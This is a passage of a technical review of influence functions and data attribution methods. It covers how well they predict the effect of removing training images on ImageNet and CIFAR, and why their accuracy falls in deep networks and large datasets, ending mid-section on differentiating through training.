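They suspected that the network had not fully converged, so they checked the size of its gradient, which should be close to zero at a minimum. It was 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50, and they concluded that the two networks were similar in this respect. But these figures are averages over batches of 128 images, and the gradient of a single batch is usually not zero even at an exact minimum of the average loss, so they are weak evidence of how far either network was from a minimum.

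So the low correlations could come from bad estimates, noisy measurements or both. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead.

### Which images looked relevant

They also displayed 25 of the 50 highest-scoring training images for each test image. For the kit fox, many showed other furred mammals, such as a red wolf, a dingo and a basenji dog, but the 25 also included a common iguana and an African elephant. For the gila monster, many showed animals with similar markings, including a banded gecko and a European fire salamander. Others showed a stingray, a coral fungus and a barrow, which have no obvious connection to a lizard.

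The relevant-looking images are evidence that the scores are not random, because a random draw of 25 images from 1,000 classes would rarely contain many wolves and dogs. But resemblance is poor evidence of influence, as it was with the CIFAR images. Basu and colleagues sensibly relied on the correlations and called the results weak overall.

### Predicting the effect of removing half the images

Park and colleagues tested several methods on ImageNet in 2023, using a ResNet-18 trained for 15 epochs. They removed half the training set at a time and measured the methods' accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

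The table gives each method's LDS. The brackets show the number of trained models the method used and its running time in minutes on one A100 GPU. The influence functions are classical ones computed with LiSSA. CIFAR-2 contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10.

| Data and model | Influence functions | TracIn | Datamodels | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | – | 0.056 (100; 100) | 0.162 (1,000; 500) | 0.203 (5; 3) |
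| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.037 (1; 20,000) | 0.056 (20; 60) | 0.199 (5,000; 2,500) | 0.271 (20; 20) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.114 (1; 18,000) | 0.077 (1; 284) | 0.344 (20,000; 176,000) | 0.416 (10; 640) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.037 (20; over 100,000) | 0.008 (1; 76) | 0.1445 (30,000; 525,000) | 0.188 (100; 2,920) |

On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days and the datamodels took a year of computing on one GPU. Classical influence functions would have taken more than two months to score the whole test set, and they predicted almost nothing. The 95% confidence interval for their score is 0.031 to 0.043, which is only slightly above zero. If we again assume a joint normal distribution, they order about 51% of pairs of subsets correctly, and TRAK orders about 56% correctly.

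TRAK is therefore the best of these methods on ImageNet, but it is still a weak predictor of the results of retraining. Park and colleagues show ImageNet examples in which the training images that TRAK scores as most helpful resemble the query and nearly always share its class. A person who looked only at those images could easily overestimate how accurate the scores are.

The datamodels' score of 0.1445 is not an upper limit for every method. A datamodel for one query has to fit about 1.28 million scores to the results of 30,000 training runs, or about 43 scores per run, compared with ten on CIFAR-10. Park and colleagues note that datamodels can outperform TRAK when they use more training runs, which would take many years of GPU time on ImageNet.

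### Is the size of the dataset to blame?

The classical score is the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method had already failed on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, so the size of ImageNet can't be the whole explanation. The QNLI result supports this. Park and colleagues limited the QNLI training set to 50,000 examples, yet the classical score was three times as high as on CIFAR-10, though still low.

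They also compared each method's CIFAR-10 scores with those of datamodels, using only the training images to which the datamodels gave a non-zero score. The rank correlation was 0.03 for classical influence functions, 0.00 for TracIn and 0.26 for TRAK with 100 models. On this measure, the classical scores were little better than random, even on a dataset that researchers now consider small.

The two scores of 0.037 are not strictly comparable, because the ImageNet score comes from an average over 20 models and the CIFAR-10 score comes from one model. Averaging usually makes attribution scores more accurate, so a single ImageNet model might have scored lower. Accuracy could therefore have fallen between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the CIFAR-10 score was already too low to fall much further.

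TRAK's scores suggest that its accuracy declines from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. With 100 models, it scored 0.355 on CIFAR-10 and 0.188 on ImageNet, about half as high. The CIFAR-10 score came from a separate experiment in which Park and colleagues left out a thresholding step that helps on that dataset. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, TRAK scored 0.271 with only 20 models. The architecture, number of classes and amount of training also differed between the datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. Seed noise limits the score on CIFAR-10, but Park and colleagues don't report how much it limits the score on ImageNet.

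The test may also have been unfair to classical influence functions, because Park and colleagues applied LiSSA to the last layer only. In a standard ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes, the last layer has about half a million of the network's nearly 12 million parameters. The score of 0.037 therefore reflects only last-layer influence. A version that used the whole network might do better, if it could be made to converge.

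They also scored only 50 to 100 queries with LiSSA, compared with 2,000 in the standard protocol. The confidence intervals in their table account for variation in the training subsets but not in the queries, so the true uncertainty is larger. Still, a useful method would score as low as 0.037 only with an unusually unlucky set of queries.

### Measuring influence with 2,000 trained networks

Neither experiment shows whether one image in 1.28 million can matter at all, which was the question that worried Basu and colleagues. Feldman and Zhang (2020) answered it in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, without using gradients or a Hessian. They wanted to know why neural networks memorise odd and mislabelled examples. Feldman had proposed that many kinds of image are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each, so a network that memorises that example does better on similar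 test images. If he was right, there should be many pairs of a training image and a test image in which the first strongly affects the network's prediction on the second.

Finding these pairs by leave-one-out retraining would require about 100 training runs for each training image to get the standard deviation of the estimates down to 0.1. For ImageNet, that is more than 100 million runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of the training set, and used all of them to estimate the influence of every image. For training image $i$ and test image $q$, the estimate is

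$$\widehat{\text{infl}}(i, q) = \Pr[q \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ in the subset}] - \Pr[q \text{ correct} \mid i \text{ not in the subset}]$$

where the probabilities are shares of the trained networks. Any given image is in the subsets of about 1,400 networks and missing from those of the other 600. If 85% of the 1,400 classify the test image correctly but only 60% of the 600 do, the training image has an influence of 0.25. An image's memorisation score is its influence on itself, which is high if networks get its label right only when they have trained on it.

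The standard error of such an estimate is at most about 0.024, so the method can detect an influence of 0.15 fairly reliably but would miss one of 0.01. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs from the same class in which the influence was at least 0.15 and the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25. They tested how stable this selection was by running it twice on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 networks each time. The two runs found 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of the pairs in each run also appeared in the other.

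| Dataset | Networks | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images with only one such training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

A single training image can matter on ImageNet, and a lot for some test images. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of those pairs looked very similar but did not come from the same series.

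But about 97% of the test images were in no such pair. If the same share applied to Basu and colleagues' network, there would be about a 94% chance that neither of their two randomly chosen test images was in such a pair. Their experiment may have been looking for large effects where there were none. For most ImageNet predictions, an accurate explanation based on training examples might have to list many images with small effects.

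On CIFAR-100 only, Feldman and Zhang also tested whether the training images in the pairs mattered as much as estimated. They removed all of these images together and trained 100 new networks. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is strong evidence that the method had found the training images that mattered for those test images.

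On ImageNet, they retrained only after removing images with high memorisation scores. About 32% of the training images had a score of at least 0.3, and removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. This supports the memorisation scores as a whole but does not test the individual pairs of training and test images.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) warns that a memorisation score based on an example's influence on itself can be a poor measure of memorisation when the training set contains near-duplicates. If the set has two copies of an odd photograph, the model can still learn from one when the other is removed, so both may get low scores. The selection on ImageNet could therefore have missed such photographs.

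Each network trained for 100 epochs, at about half an hour per epoch on eight GPUs, so training 2,000 networks took roughly 800,000 GPU-hours, or about 90 years on a single GPU. The estimates describe the average over subsets and seeds, not any particular network.

### A shortcut that failed

To save computation, Feldman and Zhang tried training only the last layer on each random subset of CIFAR-100, taking the earlier layers from one ResNet-50 trained on the full dataset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. It also found 457 pairs of images with an influence of at least 0.15, and the images in most pairs did not look alike.

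The shortcut fails because the earlier layers have already learned from every image. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training does not remove its effect on the features, and most of the memorisation seems to happen in those earlier layers. Last-layer influence functions also hold the features fixed, so they may miss the same effects. This suggests that the classical score of 0.037 understates how accurate influence functions could be with the whole network. Feldman and Zhang did not test influence functions, though, and they tried the shortcut only on CIFAR-100, so their result is not proof.

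### Influence from all the layers of a ResNet-50

Schioppa and colleagues computed influence on ImageNet using all the layers of a ResNet-50. They could score every training image by its self-influence using Arnoldi iteration with ten eigenvectors.

The ranking made visual sense. The example images from the top tenth were mislabelled or ambiguous, often with cluttered backgrounds and several objects besides the labelled one. Those from the middle tended to show several copies of the object or a busy background. In those from the bottom tenth, the labelled object usually filled most of the picture.

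For some randomly chosen images, Schioppa and colleagues also retrieved the five training images that most helped the prediction and the five that most harmed it. They searched only the ten classes that the network ranked highest for each image, which makes irrelevant results like the elephant much less likely. For a picture of strawberries, the most helpful images contained strawberries, but many were unusual, with odd shapes or other objects in view. Unusual images tend to have large gradients, which raise their scores. When all gradients were scaled to the same length, the retrieved images looked more typical, and the strawberry picture became its own most helpful training image, as expected for a picture from the training set.

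Scaling the gradients makes the results easier to interpret, but the scores then measure only the direction of an image's effect, not its size.

Schioppa and colleagues removed increasing shares of the training images, starting with those with either the highest or the lowest self-influence, and retrained the ResNet-50 each time. Removing images with low self-influence reduced test accuracy more. They suggest that the network learns more from typical images than from those it has to memorise.

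This result and Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorised images contribute more to accuracy than random ones can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Removing images at random thins out every kind of image evenly, while removing the lowest-scoring images takes away most of the clear, typical ones. The two scores may also rank images differently, since one comes from gradients at the end of a single training run and the other from thousands of runs.

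On ImageNet, Schioppa and colleagues did not test whether removing the training images with the highest influence on a particular prediction, then retraining, would change that prediction. Their removal experiment shows that self-influence is related to how useful images are in bulk, but it does not show whether the strawberry pictures affected the prediction for the strawberry query. They acknowledge that the lack of a ground truth is a practical problem for influence-based explanations, and used bulk removal and planted errors as substitutes. They made the computation possible for large models, but the accuracy of the individual scores remained unknown.

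### No newer test on the full dataset

As of December 2026, no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested influence estimates on the full ImageNet dataset by retraining. The main quantitative evidence is therefore still the scores from 2023, which predate several newer methods.

Recent work on image classifiers mostly uses CIFAR-10. *STRIDE* (2026) reports that LoGRA, an influence-function method that compresses gradients, has the highest LDS for a ResNet-9. TracIn comes second, and STRIDE's own method, which recovers scores from the effects of changing subsets of the data, comes third. TracIn's rank is surprising because Park and colleagues had reported a score of only 0.056 for it on the same dataset and architecture. The protocols may differ, but the order of the methods does not seem settled even on CIFAR-10.

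*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a more direct test of the effect of dataset size. The researchers estimated the influence of images in parts of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, then retrained ResNet-9s on random subsets of each part. Every method they tested was more accurate on smaller parts. Because the images and the architecture stayed the same, this is better evidence of an effect of size than a comparison between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the retrained networks also saw fewer images, so each image made up a larger share of their training data. The experiment stops at 50,000 images, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to ImageNet's 1.28 million.

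Vary and colleagues say LDS tests have stayed small because retraining takes so much compute. This is plausible for a network as large as ResNet-50, since training the standard protocol's 500 models at the speed of Feldman and Zhang's runs would take about 200,000 GPU-hours. Measuring the effects of data on smaller models might reduce the compute needed. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data generally had similar effects on the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, although the small models used 175 times less compute. But those changes affected the whole mix of training data, and the effect of a single image may not carry over as well.

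Training time is a weaker excuse for not training many models when they are ResNet-18s. Park and colleagues' ImageNet figures work out to 17.5 minutes of training per model on one A100, so 500 models would take about six days.

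## Why does accuracy fall in deep networks and large datasets?

Influence estimates predict the results of retraining well for logistic regression but badly for most deep networks. There are several possible causes. The loss has many minima, its Hessian may have no inverse, and training may stop before it converges. The formula leaves out second-order terms, and computing the inverse-Hessian-vector product introduces errors. The effect of one example may also be small compared with the noise from random seeds. Bae and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate these causes, but they did not measure seed noise.

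### Many minima and damping

A model with just two parameters, $a$ and $b$, can show the problem that multiple minima cause. Suppose one training example has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-2)^2$ and another, $z$, has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-3)^2$. Training on both gives $a=3$ and $b=-1$, where both losses are zero. Without $z$, every pair with $a+b=2$ is a minimum, and gradient descent from $(0,0)$ reaches the closest one, $(1,1)$. If a query's output is $a$, retraining from scratch without $z$ changes the output from 3 to 1.

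Retraining from the optimum without $z$ changes nothing, because $(3,-1)$ is still a minimum. Although $z$ determined the prediction, the influence function also gives zero, because the gradient of $z$'s loss is zero there. This case is realistic, since large networks often fit their training examples almost exactly.

Bae and colleagues call the difference between the two kinds of retraining the warm-start gap. It vanishes when the loss is strictly convex.

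Damping causes a further difference, because it amounts to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$ to the training objective, where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped. A damped estimate therefore describes a model that is penalized for moving away from $\theta^s$, much like a model retrained for only a few steps. The difference between this and retraining without the penalty is called the proximity gap.

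### Training that stopped early

Suppose training a parameter on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 had stopped at 5 instead of reaching the mean, 4. Continuing without the 10 would move the parameter to 2, a change of $-3$. But continuing with all four numbers would move it to 4, a change of $-1$, so a third of the first change comes from the extra training rather than from removing the 10.

Bae and colleagues tested how much this matters in fully connected networks trained on four datasets. They continued training once with an example and once without it, took the difference between the two sets of parameters, and added it to the original parameters before computing the query's loss. The Spearman correlation with the influence estimates rose on all four datasets:

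| Dataset | Ordinary retraining from the optimum | With the extra training subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete (predicting its strength) | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Energy (predicting a building's energy use) | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| A tenth of MNIST | -0.14 | 0.53 |
| A tenth of Fashion-MNIST | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Each experiment removed only 20 examples, so any one of these increases could be chance, but an increase in all four experiments is fairly good evidence. A constant drift in the query's loss would not affect a correlation, so the extra training probably moved the parameters to a place where the query's loss had a different slope, and the subtraction undid that change.

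### The question that the estimate answers

If influence functions do not predict retraining, it would help to know what they do predict. The answer that Bae and colleagues give is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the set of parameters that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(f(z_i,\theta),\, f(z_i,\theta^s)\big) \;+\; \epsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

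with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for a removal. Here $f(z_i,\theta)$ is the network's output on training example $z_i$.

The first term replaces the training loss. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new output $y$ has moved from the old output $y^s$:

$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y - y^s)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss as a function of the output. For squared error this is just $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$, and the correct label drops out. In effect, the model's own predictions become the labels. The current parameters are then optimal by construction, even if training stopped early, so there is no leftover training to confuse with the effect of removing $z$.

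The second term has a negative weight, so the objective falls when the model does worse on $z$. The third is the damping penalty, which keeps the parameters close to where they were.

To see why a damped influence function approximates the PBRF, write $\Delta = \theta - \theta^s$ and treat the outputs as linear in $\Delta$. Each divergence is then approximately quadratic, and their average is $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Replace the loss on $z$ with its straight-line approximation as well, and the objective becomes

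$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}G\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$$

up to a constant. Setting its gradient to zero gives $\Delta = -\epsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^s)$, which is exactly the influence estimate with the Gauss–Newton matrix and damping. The derivation needs the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, as the usual losses are, but not in its parameters. It doesn't need a converged model either.

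In the example with four numbers and a parameter stopped at 5, the PBRF without damping predicts that removing the 10 changes the parameter by $-1.67$. The influence estimate is $-1.25$, which differs because the linear approximation ignores the curvature that the 10 contributes to the loss. Both are far from the $-3$ that continued training gives.

### The measured size of each gap

Bae and colleagues divided the gap between retraining from scratch and the influence estimate into five steps. For each of 20 randomly chosen examples, they first retrained without it from the original initialisation. They then made five successive changes, which were starting from $\theta^s$ instead, adding the damping penalty, switching to the PBRF objective, linearising that objective, and computing the estimate with LiSSA. At each step they measured how far the network's outputs on the training data moved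 on average. The first four kinds of run had the same total number of passes through the data, and the retraining from scratch followed the original data order for the length of the original run.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical datasets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
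| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

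(An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. The sizes depend on the number and scale of the outputs, so they are comparable only within a row.)

In every network, nearly all of the distance comes from the three gaps. The linearisation and solver errors make up about 0.02% of the total for ResNet-20 on MNIST, and only 5% even for the transformer. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, where the four convolutional networks had proximity gaps of 4.4 to 6.5 and non-convergence gaps of 2.9 to 6.0, but linearisation errors of at most 0.001 and solver errors of at most 0.073.

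The gaps also changed with training much as the theory predicts. In a fully connected network on MNIST, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy. More damping made the linear system easier to solve and kept the parameters in a region where the approximation was better, but it widened the proximity gap. Damping therefore makes influence functions a more accurate estimate of the PBRF, but moves the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

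### First-order and solver errors

Poor approximation may matter more than these measurements suggest, because an error that is small next to the gaps can still be large next to the effect of one image. LeNet's linearisation and solver errors were at most 0.001, yet its estimates had a Spearman correlation of only 0.52 with the PBRF. Removing one of 6,000 images probably changes the outputs very little, so an error of 0.001 could be enough to scramble the ranking. AlexNet's correlation was 0.99, even though its solver error was 13 times larger than LeNet's.

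Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that treating a model as linear around its trained parameters, as TRAK does, can produce an error as large as the influence being estimated, to within a constant factor. Their proof covers models with fewer parameters than training examples. They also simulated a three-class problem with 200 parameters and examined each training example's effect on the prediction for that same example. The middle 90% of the true effects fell in the range 0.11–0.61, which linearisation inflated to 0.18–1.09.

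Linearisation did much less harm to the separation between strong and weak influences. It lowered the ratio of the 5th percentile of these self-effects to the 95th percentile of the effects on unrelated queries from 1.66 to 1.49. Random projection did more damage. Compressing the gradients to a quarter of their length lowered the ratio to 0.89, so the two groups overlapped, and compressing them to a tenth lowered it to 0.42.

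On ImageNet, Park and colleagues compressed gradients from nearly 12 million entries to 15,000, or about 0.13% of their length. This compression may explain part of TRAK's modest score there, although the theory of Tong and colleagues doesn't extend to networks with more parameters than images. How much compression a model tolerates also depends on how strong the influences are.

Basu and colleagues suspected that high curvature caused the errors in deeper networks, because it makes a first-order approximation less reliable. The evidence for this is weak. Epifano and colleagues write that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose with width and depth on Iris, while the accuracy of their last-layer estimates did not fall. But in the caption to their plot they report no significant rise in the eigenvalue, so it is unclear whether it rose. Bae and colleagues also found that depth made little difference,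 and that wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, probably because they behave more like linear models.

The solver seems to be a minor cause when researchers run it carefully. Bae and colleagues tried ten values for LiSSA's scaling, ran 5,000 or 10,000 steps and averaged five repeats. They also used the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the true Hessian. With the true Hessian, the solver error on the Concrete data rose from 0.001 to 0.017, still well below the warm-start gap of 0.079. Solver errors could still be serious in larger networks, where Park and colleagues found that LiSSA could diverge.

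### Is it the question that people ask?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and so are not fragile. They argue that most uses don't require predicting the effect of retraining exactly. To test this, they gave random labels to 10% of the images in a tenth of MNIST and ranked all the images by self-influence. When they computed self-influence from the PBRF, the top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions did about as well.

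This is good support for using the scores to clean data. It is less relevant to explaining a prediction, because the test involved no query and compared the scores only with random checking.

Someone who asks why a classifier read a 7 as a 1 usually wants to know whether it would have made the mistake without certain training images. The PBRF instead describes what would happen if the finished model had to do worse on those images while keeping its other predictions as they are. In the example with $a$ and $b$, the model would have given a different answer if it had never trained on $z$. The PBRF effect of $z$ is zero, so even an exact calculation of it would miss this cause.

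Keeping the model's predictions can also preserve the effect of a bad example. Suppose a mislabelled 7 has made the network less confident about other 7s with a bar through the stem. Retraining on the correct labels of those images would help undo the damage, but the PBRF penalises any move away from the network's current, less confident predictions. This matters most when training stopped early, because a network that fits its labels closely makes predictions nearly identical to them.

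However, some of the difference between influence estimates and retraining is not an error in influence functions. The non-convergence gap is mostly a nuisance, as Bae and colleagues argue, because people who ask about an image's influence don't want the effect of more training included. Part of the warm-start gap may be a nuisance too. Leaving out one image early in training can cause small differences that grow over thousands of steps, so a single retrained network would differ from the original for reasons that have little to do with the image. Bae and colleagues ran no control for this.

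But the rest of the warm-start gap is part of an example's effect, and an explanation should include it. Ilyas and Engstrom made accurate predictions on CIFAR-10 by differentiating through the whole training run, which accounts for how an example affected training before the model reached its final parameters. The PBRF is a sensible standard for testing a solver, but I would not substitute it for retraining to find out what caused a prediction.

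### One image in 1.28 million

Removing one training example removes a weight of 1/150 from the training objective on Iris, 1/60,000 on MNIST and about 1/1,280,000 on ImageNet. The weight of a single example is therefore about 8,500 times smaller on ImageNet than on Iris.

The predicted effect of removing an example is its influence divided by the number of training examples, so the same influence gives a smaller predicted change in a larger dataset. For an influence of 15 on a query's loss, the predicted change is $15/150 = 0.1$ on Iris but only 0.000012 on ImageNet. In Basu and colleagues' control run on ImageNet, further training alone shifted one query's loss by 0.679, about 58,000 times the predicted ImageNet change.

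A smaller change in weight makes a first-order approximation more accurate, as it did for the mean of a hundred numbers compared with the mean of four, but it also makes the true effect harder to measure. Epifano and colleagues suggest that a first-order approximation may lack the "resolution" to predict such small effects, and recommend adding higher-order terms. This seems to misidentify the problem, because higher-order terms can't make the true effect easier to measure.

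For CIFAR-10, it is possible to estimate how hard. Vary and colleagues found that the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between random halves of the training set. If the effects of images simply add up, the variance between halves is a quarter of $n$ times the mean squared effect of one image. The standard deviation between seeds is then

$$\sqrt{3.43 \times 50{,}000 / 4} \approx 207$$

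times the typical effect of one image. To get the standard error down to the size of that effect, one would have to train about 86,000 networks with the image and another 86,000 without it. With the same variance ratio on ImageNet, the noise would be about 1,050 times the typical effect. These figures are rough, because real effects don't add up exactly and are probably smaller in the full dataset than in half of it. They do show why removing one typical image and retraining once is hopeless as a test on large datasets, whatever the quality of the estimates.

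Some images are atypical, like the influential ImageNet photographs that Feldman and Zhang found. The inverse Hessian in the formula accounts for such images. If only one image constrains the parameters in some direction, the curvature of the average loss in that direction is proportional to $1/n$. Dividing by this curvature cancels the $1/n$ in the image's weight, so the image's effect need not shrink as the dataset grows. But if an image supplies most of the curvature in a direction, removing the image also removes that curvature, and the formula does not account for this change.

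### As many parameters as examples

Cook's correction for linear regression accounts for the missing curvature by dividing the influence estimate by $1-h$. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which is its share of the curvature along the direction in which removing it moves the parameters. Without regularisation, the average leverage is the number of parameters $p$ divided by the number of examples $n$, so the correction is small when examples far outnumber parameters but can be very large when there are nearly as many parameters as examples.

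Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, showed that this makes ordinary influence functions unreliable even for logistic regression, where the loss is convex and training reaches the minimum. Their rescaled influence function divides each example's estimate by $1-h_i$, with

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\, x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the example's input, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted probability and $H$ is here the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average. This is the same as taking one Newton step on the loss without the example, which means jumping to the minimum of a quadratic approximation that leaves out the example's curvature. The computation needs no new matrix inversion and takes hardly any longer than the ordinary estimate.

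They trained classifiers on features from fixed, pretrained networks or, for emails, on word counts. The last column of the table gives $1/(1-p/n)$, the correction for an example of average leverage in a model without regularisation. Their models had some regularisation, so the actual corrections were smaller.

| Data | Parameters | Training examples | Parameters per example | Correction at average leverage |
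|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | 1.27 |
| Sound clips | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| Emails | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | 4.91 |
| ImageNet, dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 | – |

For the dogs and fish, a model without regularisation could fit any labels exactly, and the correction would be infinite. In the two-parameter model, the same was true of the example $z$, which had a leverage of 1.

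Rubinstein and Hopkins removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, some random and some made up of similar or influential examples, and retrained each time. Ordinary influence usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true values in nearly every plot, with the sound clips a partial exception. As they shrank the movie review dataset, the ordinary estimates got worse, but the rescaled ones stayed accurate until the smallest samples. Strong regularisation made the two estimates agree on the dog and fish photographs, because most of the curvature then comes from the penalty and hardly changes when a photograph is removed.

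This underestimation can lower a Spearman correlation, even in a convex model. Underestimating every effect by the same factor would not change the ranking, but leverages differ between examples, so the factor does too. On the cats and dogs data, the sets with larger estimated effects did not always have larger true effects.

A theorem also supports the method. For linear regression on random data with somewhat more examples than parameters, it guarantees that the rescaled estimate stays close to the Newton step if the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt{p}$. An earlier guarantee for ordinary influence functions requires that number to be below about $n/p^2$. With $n = 9{,}600$ examples and $p = 2{,}048$ parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these limits are about 212 examples and 0.002 of an example. The earlier guarantee therefore doesn't cover removing even one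 example, though the ordinary estimate may still be accurate.

A ResNet-50 has about 20 parameters for every ImageNet image, so the same problem could well affect deep networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect logistic regression to be a good model for deep networks, though they did not test any. But Bae and colleagues measured small linearisation errors, which suggests that the missing curvature is not the main reason estimates for deep networks disagree with retraining. Damping also lowers the leverages, as regularisation does.

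### Why sums fail for groups

The usual estimate of a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, all computed with the curvature of the full dataset. But removing a group takes away more curvature than removing one example. For a quadratic loss in one direction, if the group supplies a share $s$ of the curvature, the true change in the parameters is the sum divided by $1-s$. If the group is a quarter of the data and supplies a proportional share of the curvature, the sum is 25% too small.

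The error can be much larger for a group of similar examples. If ten near-copies of one photograph together supply 90% of the curvature in some direction, removing one changes little because the other nine still constrain the parameters. But removing all ten has ten times the effect predicted by adding up their individual influence estimates. Rescaling each estimate separately barely helps, because each photograph has a leverage of only 0.09, which raises its estimate by just 10%. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that different examples contribute curvature in mostly different directions.

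Summing the influences of individual examples can still rank the effects of large groups accurately, at least for logistic regression. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They tried to make the estimates fail by choosing examples with similar features, similar gradients or large influences on the same query. The sums were often far too small, but their Spearman correlations with the true effects were between 0.89 and 0.99.

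To explain this, Koh and colleagues compared both the influence estimate and the retrained model with a Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data. On their datasets, the Newton step was close to the result of retraining, so most of the error in the influence estimate came from using the curvature of the full dataset. They proved that in some special cases, such as the removal of several copies of one example, the true effect lies approximately between the estimate and a fixed multiple of it. More regularisation brings the multiple closer to 1. They also constructed counterexamples in which no such limit holds, so the high correlations depend on the data.

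Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that the correlations arise because most examples in many datasets need a similar correction. The sums are then too small by about the same factor and keep their order. This may also be why missing curvature does little harm to the linear datamodeling score. Random halves of a dataset all lose roughly half the curvature, so the sums should be wrong by a similar factor for each.

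*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) examined other information that is lost when influence scores are summed. A group's total can be near zero because none of its members matters or because large effects cancel. The paper measured the variation within a group as half the variance of its members' influence scores. Among random groups of equal size, those with more variation tended to have larger errors.

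Their correction accounts for the curvature lost when the group is removed. The simplest version keeps the direction of the summed estimate and multiplies its length by $1/(1-s)$, with $s$ measured along that direction. A second version splits the group into two clusters by gradient similarity and rescales each cluster's contribution separately, so the direction can change too.

They tested both versions on 100 random groups and 100 queries for each of three models. The table gives the median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike a correlation, falls when the predictions have the wrong scale.

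| Model and data | Share of data removed | One correction for the group | Separate corrections for two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.891 | 0.945 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10% | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.965 | 0.975 |

The single correction beat the plain sum on all three models, and splitting the group improved the predictions further, mostly on the dogs and fish. But Choi and colleagues compared their predictions with the PBRF instead of with retrained models. For logistic regression that makes little difference. For the ResNet-9, the high $R^2$ means that the method predicts how the trained network would respond to a small, local change. That response still differs as much as before from the result of training without the group. Random groups are also easier to predict, because they rarely contain all the copies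 of any example.

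## Does differentiating through the whole training run restore accuracy?

The influence formula uses only the parameters at the end of training, so it can miss examples that shaped the network earlier. Differentiating through the whole run instead follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step. On CIFAR-10 this restores most of the accuracy, but only for one fixed training run with a suitable training recipe. Each query also takes several times as much computation as training the network.

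### One example, step by step

Suppose training uses plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and example $z$ has a small extra weight $\epsilon$. Each step is then

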